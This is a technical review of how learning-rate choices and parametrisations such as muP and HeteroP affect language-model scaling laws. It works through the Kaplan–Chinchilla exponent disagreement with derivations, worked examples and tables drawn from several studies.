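The fitted rate did better at both target sizes, leading on MMLU and CMMLU, multiple-choice tests in English and Chinese, through most of training. The 4-billion-parameter models were then trained on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text as the learning rate was lowered. The fitted rate finished ahead, with 43.5% against 42.2% on MMLU and 42.8% against 40.6% on CMMLU.

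Zhou and colleagues take this as a challenge to muP at large scale, but their models' width and depth increased very little. The 4-billion-parameter target was only 1.5 times as wide as its proxy and had the same depth. The 12-billion-parameter target was twice as wide and 1.7 times as deep. A failure after such small increases is weak evidence about how muP scales, and the rest of the recipe is a more likely cause.

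One possible cause is the length rule, which was tested only with a cosine schedule. But it can't have been far off, because going from 200 to 500 billion tokens, it divides the learning rate by 1.6, while the fitted exponent divides it by 1.4. Another possible cause is weight decay, which Zhou and colleagues say they changed in proportion to the learning rate. If they did this for muP's width correction too, the decay became weaker in wider models, whereas independent decay makes $\lambda$ larger. They also didn't sweep the learning rate on the 12-billion-parameter target, so the test shows which recipe did better there but not how far either was from the optimum.

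They suggest why muP might matter less in current models. Query-key normalisation kept the attention scores from growing with width under SP, and the growth returned when they removed it. Giving the embeddings, hidden layers, router and output layer separate learning rates brought almost no improvement. This conflicts with the speed-ups that Mlodozeniec and colleagues got from separate settings, although they searched many more settings and their benefit shrank with scale.

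*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches, using muP for width and a fitted line for training length. It also used mixture-of-experts models, but trained them with Muon. In runs of 1.3 billion tokens, the best learning rate stayed the same under muP but shifted under SP as width grew eightfold, which took the models from 0.6 to 30.7 billion total parameters. In runs of 40 to 100 billion tokens, the best rate fell slightly as training got longer, and it was nearly the same for a model with 5.6 billion parameters and one twice as wide.

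They then trained a 10.8-billion-parameter proxy at five learning rates for about 500 billion tokens. They fitted a line to the best learning rates between 255 and 502 billion tokens and extrapolated it to 10 trillion tokens. This gave a learning rate of 0.000385, which they used for a 155-billion-parameter model. The final run took about 98 times as much compute as the five proxy runs.

Training was stable, but Kim and colleagues could not run a sweep at full size to check the learning rate. The line fits well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the points are successive checkpoints of the same five runs and so aren't independent. The points also span only a twofold range of tokens, and the line extends that range twentyfold.

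### The effective learning rate

Such long extrapolations assume that the best rate follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12-block transformers with 22 to 707 million parameters, trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. They used AdamW with a fixed batch size and weight decay. The line bent upwards as either $N$ or $D$ grew, so extrapolating from small runs gave rates that were too low for large ones.

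A quantity called the effective learning rate came much closer to a straight line. Normalisation layers cancel changes in the overall size of most weight matrices, so what matters is how far a step turns the weights. If $\hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$ is the direction of the weights $w$, the effective learning rate at step $t$ is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}(t) = \lVert \hat w_{t+1} - \hat w_t\rVert$$

For example, a step of length 0.1 at right angles to weights of length 10 has an effective rate of about 0.01. For small steps that mostly turn the weights, this nearly equals the relative update that Kosson and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues averaged it over the run and over all layers except the embedding.

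A proposed explanation for the bend is the time the weights take to settle at their long-run size, which is about $1/(2\eta\lambda)$ steps for learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$. Once the weights have settled, the effective rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, so halving it requires dividing the learning rate by four. Before then, the effective rate is proportional to $\eta$, so halving it only requires halving the learning rate. Longer runs need lower learning rates, which make the weights settle more slowly. The best learning rate therefore falls less steeply as runs get longer, even if the best effective rate follows a straight line.

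This may explain only part of the bend. Yang and colleagues illustrate slow settling with a learning rate of $2^{-16}$, at which the weights need about 330,000 steps to settle, more than the 200,000 in their longest run. Bjorck and colleagues' formula gives a best rate of about 0.0004 for the largest model on 100 billion tokens, at which the weights would settle in about 13,000 steps.

The table shows the compute involved in extrapolating the learning rate from shorter runs of the 707-million-parameter model to 100 billion tokens. The first column gives the compute used for the fit as a share of the target run's compute. It counts only one run per fitted point, so it omits most of the compute used in the sweeps. The other columns give the extra compute the target run would need to make up for the error in the predicted learning rate.

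| Compute for the fitted runs | Fitting the learning rate | Fitting the effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The worst of these errors raised the loss by only 0.007 nats. Yang and colleagues also report that extrapolating over data works better than extrapolating over model size. That holds on average over their test runs, but when they fitted the ordinary learning rate, the two did about equally well for this target.

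AdamH lets a developer set the effective rate directly, unlike AdamW, because it keeps the weights and the updates at fixed norms, much as MuonH does. On a 64-million-parameter model, AdamH's best rate followed an almost perfectly straight line in $D$. The evidence for the bend comes from one architecture at small sizes, and *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws* (2026) still found an ordinary power law in $N$ and $D$ realistic for its own runs. If the bend continues at larger scales, formulas fitted to short runs will give learning rates that are too low for the longest ones.

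## How does a mistuned learning rate distort a scaling law?

If some of the runs used to fit a scaling law had a poor learning rate, their regret (the extra loss from mistuning) appears in the fit as an effect of model size or data. The distortion depends less on the size of the regret than on how it varies across runs.

### Adding regret to the law

The simplest correction is to give regret its own term, $R$:

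$$\text{Loss} = E + A N^{-a} + B D^{-b} + R$$

In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted a law of this kind. They trained two language-model architectures, based on Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, at five compute budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and swept the learning rate and batch size for every model size at every budget. They first fitted the lowest loss from each sweep as a function of model size and data. Then they used all the runs, including the badly tuned ones, to fit the extra loss from a wrong learning rate or batch size. The complete law predicted the losses with an average error of 0.25% for one architecture and 0.27% for the other.

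Studies that train each model at a single learning rate can't estimate $R$ this way, but a simple model shows what they risk. Suppose the best rate varies as $N^{-g}$, and a developer tunes the rate at size $N_0$ and then uses it for every model. At size $N$ the rate is wrong by a factor of $(N/N_0)^g$, and the parabola for regret gives

$$R = \frac{k}{2}\,g^2\left(\ln\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the curvature of the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate.

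### How the best size moves

At a fixed compute budget, a model that is 1% larger trains on about 1% fewer tokens. Substituting $D = C/6N$ into the law and differentiating with respect to $\ln N$ gives the slope of the IsoFLOP profile:

$$-aAN^{-a} + bBD^{-b} + k g^2 \ln\frac{N}{N_0}$$

The first term is the reduction in loss from a larger model, and the second is the increase from having less data. They balance at the true best size, $N_{\text{opt}}$. The third term comes from the regret, and it is positive at $N_{\text{opt}}$ if $N_{\text{opt}}$ is larger than $N_0$. In that case the measured loss is rising with model size at $N_{\text{opt}}$, so its minimum lies at a smaller size.

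Dividing the regret's slope by the curvature of the profile tells us roughly how far the minimum moves:

$$\ln\frac{N_{\text{app}}}{N_{\text{opt}}} \approx -\,\frac{k g^2 \ln(N_{\text{opt}}/N_0)}{a^2P + b^2Q + k g^2}$$

$N_{\text{app}}$ is the apparent best size. $P$ and $Q$ are the values, at the true best size, of the reducible loss terms $AN^{-a}$ and $BD^{-b}$, which more parameters and more data, respectively, would remove. Both shrink as compute grows, which flattens the profile, so the same regret moves the minimum further.

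Because $g$ is squared, the result doesn't depend on whether the best rate falls or rises with size. In both cases, mistuning raises the loss most for the models furthest from $N_0$, and the apparent best size moves towards $N_0$.

### An illustrative example

As an illustrative example, let $a = b = 0.35$, so the true model-size exponent $p$ is 0.5, and let both reducible terms be 0.1 nats at the true best size. Take $k = 0.038$ from Fong and colleagues' sweeps, $g = 0.25$, and a true best size 100 times the tuned size.

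The learning rate is then too high by a factor of $100^{0.25} \approx 3.2$, which adds a regret of about 0.025 nats. The slope of the regret is $0.038 \times 0.25^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.011$, and the curvature of the profile is about 0.027. The shift in $\ln N$ is therefore about −0.41, so the apparent best size is 0.67 times the true one. This small regret can shrink the apparent best size by a third because the profile is so flat that, without any regret, the loss at twice the best size would be only 0.006 nats higher.

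The next table continues the same example from the tuned size upwards. Since $p = 0.5$, each tenfold increase in the best size takes 100 times as much compute.

| True best size, relative to $N_0$ | Relative compute | Each reducible term (nats) | Rate too high by | Regret (nats) | Apparent size / true size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.22 | 1.8 | 0.006 | 0.91 |
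| 100 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.025 | 0.67 |

A line fitted to the apparent best sizes on logarithmic axes gives $p \approx 0.46$ instead of 0.5. The points lie close to the line, so the developer would not see the error in the plot. If the developer had tuned the largest model instead of the smallest, the best sizes at small budgets would look too large, and the line would again be too flat.

The result is sensitive to both $g$ and the curvature $k$. In Fong and colleagues' runs, where width, depth and data grew together, the best learning rate fell only as $N^{-0.14}$, with a 95% interval for the exponent from 0.05 to 0.22. With $g = 0.14$, the best size in the last row shrinks by an eighth instead of a third. Wang and colleagues' formula for the Qwen3.5-based models implies a $k$ of about 0.041 for 50 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens, but 0.020 for 500 million parameters and 33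 billion tokens. Halving $k$ in the example reduces the shrinkage from a third to a fifth.

A learning rate that is off by a factor of 3.2 is also outside the range where the parabola is reliable, since Fong and colleagues' losses departed from it when the rate was off by more than about a factor of 2. Wang and colleagues use a hyperbolic cosine, which matches the parabola near the minimum and rises faster further away. With this curve, the regret in the example rises to 0.028 nats and the shrinkage to 38%. Real loss curves often rise even faster at learning rates above the optimum, where training can become unstable.

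### Equal, random and size-dependent regret

If every run has the same regret, the constant term $E$ absorbs it and the recommended model size stays right. The only error is in the loss forecasts, which are too high for anyone who tunes the learning rate properly.

Regret that grows with scale makes added compute look less useful than it is. A law fitted to the MuonH runs without HyperP in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* would understate the benefit of compute in this way. Those runs briefly kept up with the Muon baseline at intermediate scales, but a learning-rate mismatch left them only 0.70 times as compute-efficient at the largest budget.

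Random regret, unrelated to model size, mostly adds noise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on parameter counts instead of losses, altering the counts of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained and refitting the law. Multiplying every count by the same number left the size exponent $a$ almost unchanged. Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty, though they also lowered $a$ slightly. But when the error grew or shrank steadily with model size, $a$ changed in proportion, and the optimal number of tokens per parameter changed with compute. They conclude that the original results withstand sizable errors, and that systematic errors affect them most.

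Noise from too little hyperparameter search can hide a scaling law completely. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They chose hyperparameters by random search and varied the number of combinations tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 combinations, and the fit was unreliable with 16. A law appeared with 64 but became accurate only with 256. The number of combinations mattered far more than how they counted parameters.

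Their results also suggest that random search can cause bias, because small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four combinations at each size therefore has a 28% chance of finding one that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The same tuning effort leaves small models further from their best achievable loss, which exaggerates the advantage of larger models.

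### Which models suffer most?

So far the best rate has depended only on model size, but training length affects it too. Along an IsoFLOP profile the smaller models train for longer, and longer runs usually need lower rates. Suppose the best rate varies as $N^{-u}D^{-v}$. At fixed compute it then varies as $N^{-(u-v)}$, and the slope of the regret is

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln N} = k\,(u-v)\,\ln\frac{\eta}{\eta^*}$$

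where $\eta$ is the rate used and $\eta^*$ is the best rate for that model and training length. A rate that is too high penalises the larger models on the profile if $u$ exceeds $v$, and the smaller ones if $v$ exceeds $u$. In the first case the apparent best size is too small, and in the second it is too large. If the rate is too low, both effects reverse.

Published fits disagree about which exponent is larger, as this table shows for a rate that is too high:

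| Fitted rule for the best rate | Exponent of size | Exponent of tokens | Exponent of size at fixed compute | Apparent best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law, best batch size | −0.71 | +0.31 | −1.02 | Too small |
| Wang and colleagues, best batch size | −0.41 | −0.15 | −0.26 | Too small |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed batch size | −0.38 | −0.39 | +0.01 | About right |
| Bjorck and colleagues, fixed batch size | −0.23 | −0.32 | +0.09 | Too large |

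The third row follows from the second because Wang and colleagues assume that the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size, and their best batch size grows with the number of tokens. A fixed batch size also causes some regret, which the row leaves out. The choice of batch size alone can therefore remove or reverse the bias.

Suppose Bjorck and colleagues' formula holds, and a developer tunes the learning rate on a proxy model, then reuses it for a model with 10 times as many parameters, trained on 10 times as many tokens. The rate is then 3.5 times too high, a slightly larger error than in the earlier example. With the same reducible terms of 0.1 nats, the apparent best size is now about 19% too large instead of a third too small.

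The curvature can also vary along the profile. In Wang and colleagues' fit, a wrong rate hurts less as either model size or data grows, but data has the stronger effect. At equal compute, larger models train on fewer tokens, so they are slightly more sensitive to a wrong rate. The power law for the best rate may also fail at small sizes. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a formula in which the best rate levels off as models shrink, so the drift is weaker among the smallest models.

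The slope $p$ changes only when the percentage error in the best size grows or shrinks with compute. If every best size is 20% too large, the line through them moves up but keeps its slope. A fixed learning rate is likely to make the error change with compute, because the best rate usually moves further from it as models grow and train for longer. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a similar shift for kernel regression, which fits a linear model to fixed features. The best learning rate there falls as compute grows, whereas an earlier analysis of compute-optimal training had assumed a fixed rate.

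Mistuning can also make $p$ too high in language models. Porian and colleagues think this partly explains Kaplan and colleagues' high estimate. Similar errors can distort comparisons of width and depth. The Gemstones paper checks for this by refitting its scaling laws to models trained at half the learning rate.

### Chimera and HeteroP

*Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an Adobe Research study of an image and video generator, measured this bias most directly. The study fitted one set of scaling laws to models with transferred hyperparameters and another to a matched family trained under SP.

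Chimera is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image or video step by step. Its loss is the mean squared error of its predictions, so it is not measured in nats. Three quarters of its attention layers use a method whose compute grows linearly with input length, and the rest use full attention. Nearly all its feedforward layers are mixtures of 56 experts, of which 8 process each token. $N$ includes only the parameters active for a given token.

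In a model like this, "width" is really several numbers. When the main hidden vectors become four times as long, the inputs to some matrices grow fourfold, others grow by a different factor, and a few don't grow at all. HeteroP therefore computes two ratios between the target and the proxy. One is the ratio of the number of inputs, $m_W$, which it calculates separately for each group of weights. The other is the ratio of depths, $m_L$, which is the same for the whole model. The main rules are:

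| Setting | Factor |
|---|---|
| Initial variance, hidden weights | $1/m_W$ |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | $1/m_W$ |
| Weight decay, hidden weights | $m_W$ |
| Learning rate, input layers, biases, normalisation and output layer | 1 |
| Multiplier on the final output | $1/m_W$ |
| Multiplier on attention and feedforward outputs | $1/m_L$ |
| Adam's $\epsilon$, inside blocks | $1/(m_W m_L)$ |

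These are muP's rules for width with independent weight decay, plus CompleteP's depth exponent of 1. HeteroP adds a separate ratio for each group. For example, a small convolution that always combines the same number of neighbouring tokens has $m_W = 1$, so it keeps the base learning rate at every model size.

The proxy had 4 blocks, a width of 512 and 22 million active parameters. Its base learning rate was 0.001 and its base weight decay was 0.01. The final model had 32 blocks and a width of 2,048, so matrices that read the main hidden vectors had $m_W = 4$, a learning rate of 0.00025 and a weight decay of 0.04. The final model multiplied each attention and feedforward output by 1/8.

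### The learning-rate sweeps

Ge and colleagues tested base learning rates from 0.00005 to 0.003, training every model for 50,000 steps. One series varied the width, producing models with 20 million to 1.12 billion active parameters. Another kept the width fixed and varied the depth from 4 to 32 blocks, producing models with 20 to 150 million active parameters.

Under HeteroP, the best base rate stayed at about 0.001 in both series, never moving by more than one grid step. Larger models also reached a lower loss at every rate tested. Under SP, the best rate rose with width, from 0.0001 for the narrowest model to about 0.0006 for the wider ones, and fell with depth. High rates also caused instability. The loss shot up at a rate of about 0.0004 for the narrowest SP model and at 0.002 for the deepest models.

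The rise in the best learning rate with width is unusual, since under SP it normally falls. Part of the reason may be that this version of SP keeps the initial variance of hidden weights constant, whereas the usual version lowers it as $1/n$. Wide layers therefore start with larger weights than usual, and a step of a given size changes them proportionally less. This should weaken the usual fall in the best rate, but it doesn't obviously explain why the rate rises.

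### How the fitted law changed

To fit the scaling law, Ge and colleagues trained on 256 by 256 pixel images and got 36 usable runs covering 29 model sizes. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup so that a checkpoint from the middle of a long run could stand in for a shorter run. They then trained a matched SP family in which every model used the learning rate tuned on the proxy.

They estimated the best model sizes in two ways. The envelope method plots the loss of every run against the compute used so far and records which model has the lowest loss at each compute level. The other fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP profile.

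| Method | $p$, HeteroP | $p$, SP | Token exponent, HeteroP | Token exponent, SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.505 | 0.588 | 0.484 | 0.392 |
| IsoFLOP | 0.481 | 0.581 | 0.511 | 0.410 |

Under HeteroP, the optimal model size and number of tokens grow at nearly the same rate. Under SP, the fit allocates more of any added compute to model size. The difference in $p$ makes the predicted optimal model size grow by an extra factor of about 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute. Ge and colleagues calculate that three tenfold increases beyond the fitted range would give a model about twice too large and correspondingly undertrained.

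Fitting error alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A third method, which fits the whole loss formula to the HeteroP runs, gave a $p$ of 0.516 with an 80% interval from 0.503 to 0.546. All three HeteroP estimates are within 0.035 of each other, while SP raised $p$ by 0.083 with one of the first two methods and by 0.100 with the other. However, the SP fits have no matching interval, and the study has not been repeated with a second SP family.

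For comparison, switching from images to video under HeteroP raised $p$ to 0.564 with the envelope method and 0.555 with IsoFLOP profiles. Ge and colleagues suggest that video needs more model capacity because the model must also represent motion. Changing the parametrisation affected $p$ more than switching from images to video did, so a study that compared images and video under SP could easily have mistaken a tuning problem for a property of video.

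### Does the derivation predict this?

The simple derivation predicts the opposite. The rate was tuned on a proxy smaller than the models in the scaling family, so regret should grow with size, which would lower both the apparent best sizes and $p$. The unusual upward drift of the best SP rate doesn't explain the discrepancy, because squaring $g$ removes the direction of the drift. Something else must have hurt the smaller models more, or made the larger ones look better as compute grew.

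One possibility is that the shared rate was too high for the whole family. At the proxy's size, all of HeteroP's ratios are 1, so HeteroP and SP are identical and should have the same best rate, about 0.001. That is ten times the best SP rate for the narrowest model in the width sweep but less than twice the best rate for the wider ones, so the regret would be largest in the narrow models. However, the paper doesn't state the SP rate it used, and the narrowest model in the sweep was already unstable at 0.0004. The family also gets deeper as it gets wider, from 16 to 32 blocks in the listed models, which lowers the best rate and weakens this explanation. Finally, a regret concentrated in small models raises $p$ only if its effect on the best size grows with compute.

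Training length could explain the rise in $p$ more directly. The smaller models at each budget trained for longer, and a constant learning rate isn't lowered for longer runs. If training length affects the best rate more than model size does, as in Bjorck and colleagues' formula, the apparent best size is too large by an amount that grows with compute. In the earlier calculation with that formula, the best size was 19% too large after a hundredfold increase in compute, which raises $p$ by about 0.04, or about half the observed rise. The SP sweeps all stopped at 50,000 steps, so they don't show how the best rate changed with training length.

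Instability may also have contributed. Several of the large SP models had loss spikes late in training. A spike can remove a model from the envelope, and a larger model that is earlier in its own run then takes its place. This would favour large models at the highest budgets, where few runs determine the fit. If spikes account for much of the effect, the parabola for regret is the wrong model for it.

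The SP family differed from the HeteroP family in more than its learning rates. For example, it had no multipliers on its block outputs, and its weight decay didn't grow with width. For a model with 2 billion active parameters, adding all of HeteroP's rules cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2.4. Ge and colleagues attribute the change in $p$ to mistuned learning rates, but they didn't check this by training an SP family with the rate tuned separately for each model. The result also comes from a single diffusion architecture with an unusual drift in its best learning rate, so the size and direction of the bias may not carry over to language models.

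A smaller comparison on language gave a similar result. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers on web text with a context of only 100 tokens. They found preliminary evidence that muP uses parameters more efficiently than SP, so that under muP the best model size grows more slowly with compute and the best number of tokens per parameter rises. They interpret this as a real difference between the parametrisations, and define the loss in their scaling laws as the lowest from a hyperparameter sweep. If they are right, some of the gap in Chimera could remain even if every SP model had a well-tuned learning rate.

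## How much of the Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreement came from tuning?

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws concerns the model-size exponent $p$. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at 0.73 or higher in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.5 in 2022. Researchers call the second result the Chinchilla law, after the model Hoffmann's team trained to test it. Badly chosen training settings explain part of the gap, and much of the rest comes from differences in which parameters each team counted.

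### The two laws

Kaplan and colleagues got two values of $p$ from their runs. In a direct fit, the best model size grew as $C^{0.88}$. But most of the runs used a batch of half a million tokens whatever the model size, which they knew wasted compute. They therefore estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a much smaller batch, which lowered $p$ to 0.73, the value they recommended for predictions.

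Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent relating compute-optimal model size to compute in three ways. They got 0.50 from the envelope of their training curves, 0.49 from IsoFLOP profiles, and 0.46 by fitting the whole loss formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the third estimate, and its corrected fit gives 0.51.

The table shows what each value implies for a developer who gets 100 times as much compute.

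| $p$ | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter (TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 58 times as many | 1.7 times as many | 33 times fewer |
| 0.73 | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many | 8 times fewer |
| 0.50 | 10 times as many | 10 times as many | Unchanged |

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", so developers prioritized model size over data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have had only 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

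Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam and a peak learning rate 2.5 times as high as Gopher's, so its lead over Gopher doesn't come from size alone. A smaller, better-controlled test compared two models trained with $10^{21}$ FLOPs each and the same batch size, peak learning rate and aspect ratio. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, about the size the Chinchilla law recommends, finished with a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model, about the size the Kaplan law recommends.

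### Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, a cosine curve that reached zero after about 130 billion tokens, and took the losses of shorter runs from intermediate checkpoints. At an early checkpoint the learning rate is still close to its peak, so the loss is higher than in a run whose schedule ends at that point. This makes training on less data look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the best model size doesn't follow a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes.

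"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, clearly so when the cosine schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run. It did not show that the mismatch changes the exponent $p$. If the loss rose equally for every model on an IsoFLOP profile, the model size with the lowest loss would stay the same.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues used results from early in training instead of training their models to convergence. But Hoffmann and colleagues' runs also stopped short of convergence, so this can't explain the disagreement.

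### Correcting one error at a time

Porian and colleagues tested the possible causes by reproducing the earlier law and removing its suspected errors one by one. They trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. The datasets were RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, and OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan and colleagues' data. For each of 12 compute budgets, they found the best model size from an IsoFLOP profile. They report 95% intervals for the RefinedWeb results.

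| Set-up | $p$, RefinedWeb | Interval | Best TPP, RefinedWeb | $p$, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 | 8–1,536 | 0.864 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 | 9–232 | 0.699 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 | 7–50 | 0.603 |
| Matched cosine decay | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 | 10–39 | 0.574 |
| Tuned optimizer, no decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 | 14–16 | 0.518 |

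Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding table out of the parameter count $N$ because this gave cleaner trends. They also left out the output layer, probably because their models used the same weights for both. Looking up an embedding takes almost no computation, but the output layer multiplies a vector by a matrix with one row for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. In Porian and colleagues' smallest model, leaving out the output layer removes 94% of the parameters that do any computation, compared with 8% in their largest.

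This error raises $p$ in two ways. First, it widens the range of model sizes. Two of their models have 15.6 and 149 million parameters, or 4.3 and 113.5 million without the output layer, so the error raises the ratio of their sizes from 9.6 to 26.4. If each model is the best size for its budget and $p$ is truly 0.5, the compute ratio grows by the same factor, from 91 to 252, and $p$ comes out at $\ln 26.4/\ln 252 \approx 0.59$. Second, the error undercounts the compute of small models the most. At a given counted budget, the smallest model gets almost 16 times as many tokens as the budget really allows, and the largest gets 9% more. Small models therefore appear to be the best size at low budgets when they aren't. Neither effect involves tuning, and correcting the count required no new training.

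**Warmup.** Kaplan and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. At a budget of $2.5\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, near the bottom of Porian and colleagues' range, a 5-million-parameter model trains for about 1,500 steps with the same batch size, and a 37-million-parameter model for only about 210. Both runs end during warmup, with the learning rate at half of its intended peak for the smaller model and only 7% for the larger one.

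At low compute budgets, the long warmup thus penalises the larger models, because they train for the fewest steps, and the best size looks too small. At high budgets, all the competitive models finish the warmup, so the error shrinks. The line through the best sizes is therefore too steep, because it starts too low and ends in about the right place. Porian and colleagues corrected this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it has parameters. The loss changes little over a wide range of warmup lengths. For a 108-million-parameter model trained on 2.1 billion tokens, any warmup between a quarter of this length and eight times it gave a loss between 3.528 and 3.546. A warmup sixteen times this length, slightly longer than Kaplan and colleagues used, gave 3.586.

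The original schedule barely decayed the learning rate for the best models, because none of them trained for more than 10 billion tokens, and by then the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. Porian and colleagues next gave every run its own cosine schedule, ending at 1% of the peak. This lowered the loss substantially, and more so at higher compute, but the exponent $p$ fell by only 0.03. Their final set-up kept the learning rate constant after warmup and still gave $p = 0.497$. A matched schedule does produce better models, as Hoffmann and colleagues claimed, but it isn't needed to get their exponent.

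Up to this point, every model had used a batch of 256 sequences (half a million tokens), a learning rate of 0.003 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.95. $\beta_2$ sets how many steps Adam averages squared gradients over, about 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Small batches give noisier gradients, so they need the longer average.

Porian and colleagues swept all three settings in 642 runs on models with up to 221 million parameters. They then fitted power laws for the best learning rate and batch size, and used these laws to choose settings for every model. The last two columns show how many steps each model takes at 20 tokens per parameter.

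| Parameters | Learning rate | Batch (sequences) | $\beta_2$ | Steps, old batch | Steps, tuned batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5M | 0.013 | 20 | 0.99 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 57M | 0.0059 | 104 | 0.99 | 2,200 | 5,400 |
| 220M | 0.0038 | 256 | 0.95 | 8,400 | 8,400 |
| 901M | 0.0024 | 640 | 0.95 | 34,400 | 13,800 |

The original settings were nearly right for the 220-million-parameter model and far off for the smallest ones. The large batch probably raised $p$ the same way the long warmup did. Small models trained for many tokens still got enough steps, while the larger models on the same low-budget profile got only a few hundred. The learning rate's effect is harder to predict, because a rate of 0.003 was too low for small models, and this can make the best size look either too large or too small. Since all three settings changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the fall in $p$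 came from the learning rate.

The sweep also covered only runs at 20 TPP, the optimal ratio under the Chinchilla law, which could have biased the result toward that law. Porian and colleagues checked this by using the sweep's training curves to estimate how well each model would have performed with settings tuned for its own TPP. The estimate of $p$ changed by less than 0.032, moving further from Kaplan and colleagues' value.

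At the lowest compute budgets, the shorter warmup and the tuned optimizer each reduced the loss by up to 0.5 nats, but they made little difference at the highest budgets. Kaplan and colleagues' long warmup and large batch made the losses of small models too high, while leaving the output layer out of the compute count made their compute too low. These errors nearly cancelled in a plot of loss against compute, so Kaplan and colleagues could not have seen the problem there. Porian and colleagues' first and last curves of loss against compute almost coincide.

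### Can counting explain everything?

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that parameter counting explains most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.5. If the aspect ratio stays constant as a model grows, the number of parameters outside the embeddings, $M$, is proportional to the cube of the width. The embedding table is proportional to the width itself, so the total is

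$$N = M + \omega M^{1/3}$$

where $\omega$ is about 47,500 for Hoffmann and colleagues' models. Embeddings make up half of the total when $M$ is about 10 million. In much smaller models they make up nearly all of it, so $N$ grows only as $M^{1/3}$. The term $AN^{-a}$ in the loss formula then falls as $M^{-a/3}$, and the exponent for a researcher who counts only $M$ becomes

$$p = \frac{b}{a/3 + b} \approx 0.76$$

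instead of 0.51. Between these two extremes the relation between best size and compute isn't a power law at all, but a short stretch of it looks like one.

Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the Chinchilla law for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, roughly Kaplan and colleagues' range. Counting only $M$, they found a $p$ of 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones.

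This account attributes almost none of the disagreement to the warmup problem, but Porian and colleagues' experiments show that the problem is real. The simulation may overstate the effect of counting, because it applies the Chinchilla law to models about a hundred times smaller than any Hoffmann and colleagues trained. It also assumes that every run is as well tuned as theirs. Still, it shows that the counting error alone is large enough to produce roughly the published value.

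Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total, and fitted $p$ under several conditions:

| Parameters counted | Learning rate | Decay | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-embedding | Best for each model | None | 0.74 |
| All | Best for each model | None | 0.49 |
| All | 0.001 for every model | None | 0.58 |
| All | Best for each model | One cosine run per model | 0.46 |
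| All | Best for each model | Six cosine runs per model | 0.49 |

The last two rows imitate the schedules of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues. Switching from the Kaplan schedule to the Hoffmann schedule raised $p$ slightly, but it should have fallen under Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation.

The second and third rows are more useful because they differ only in the learning rate. Using one rate for every model raised $p$ by 0.09. That is about a third of the effect of counting, but the evidence is weak. The models had a context of only 16 tokens, the sweep tested four learning rates, and the shared rate was the lowest of the four. Pearce and Song give no uncertainty for these fits, which cover less than a sixfold range of sizes.

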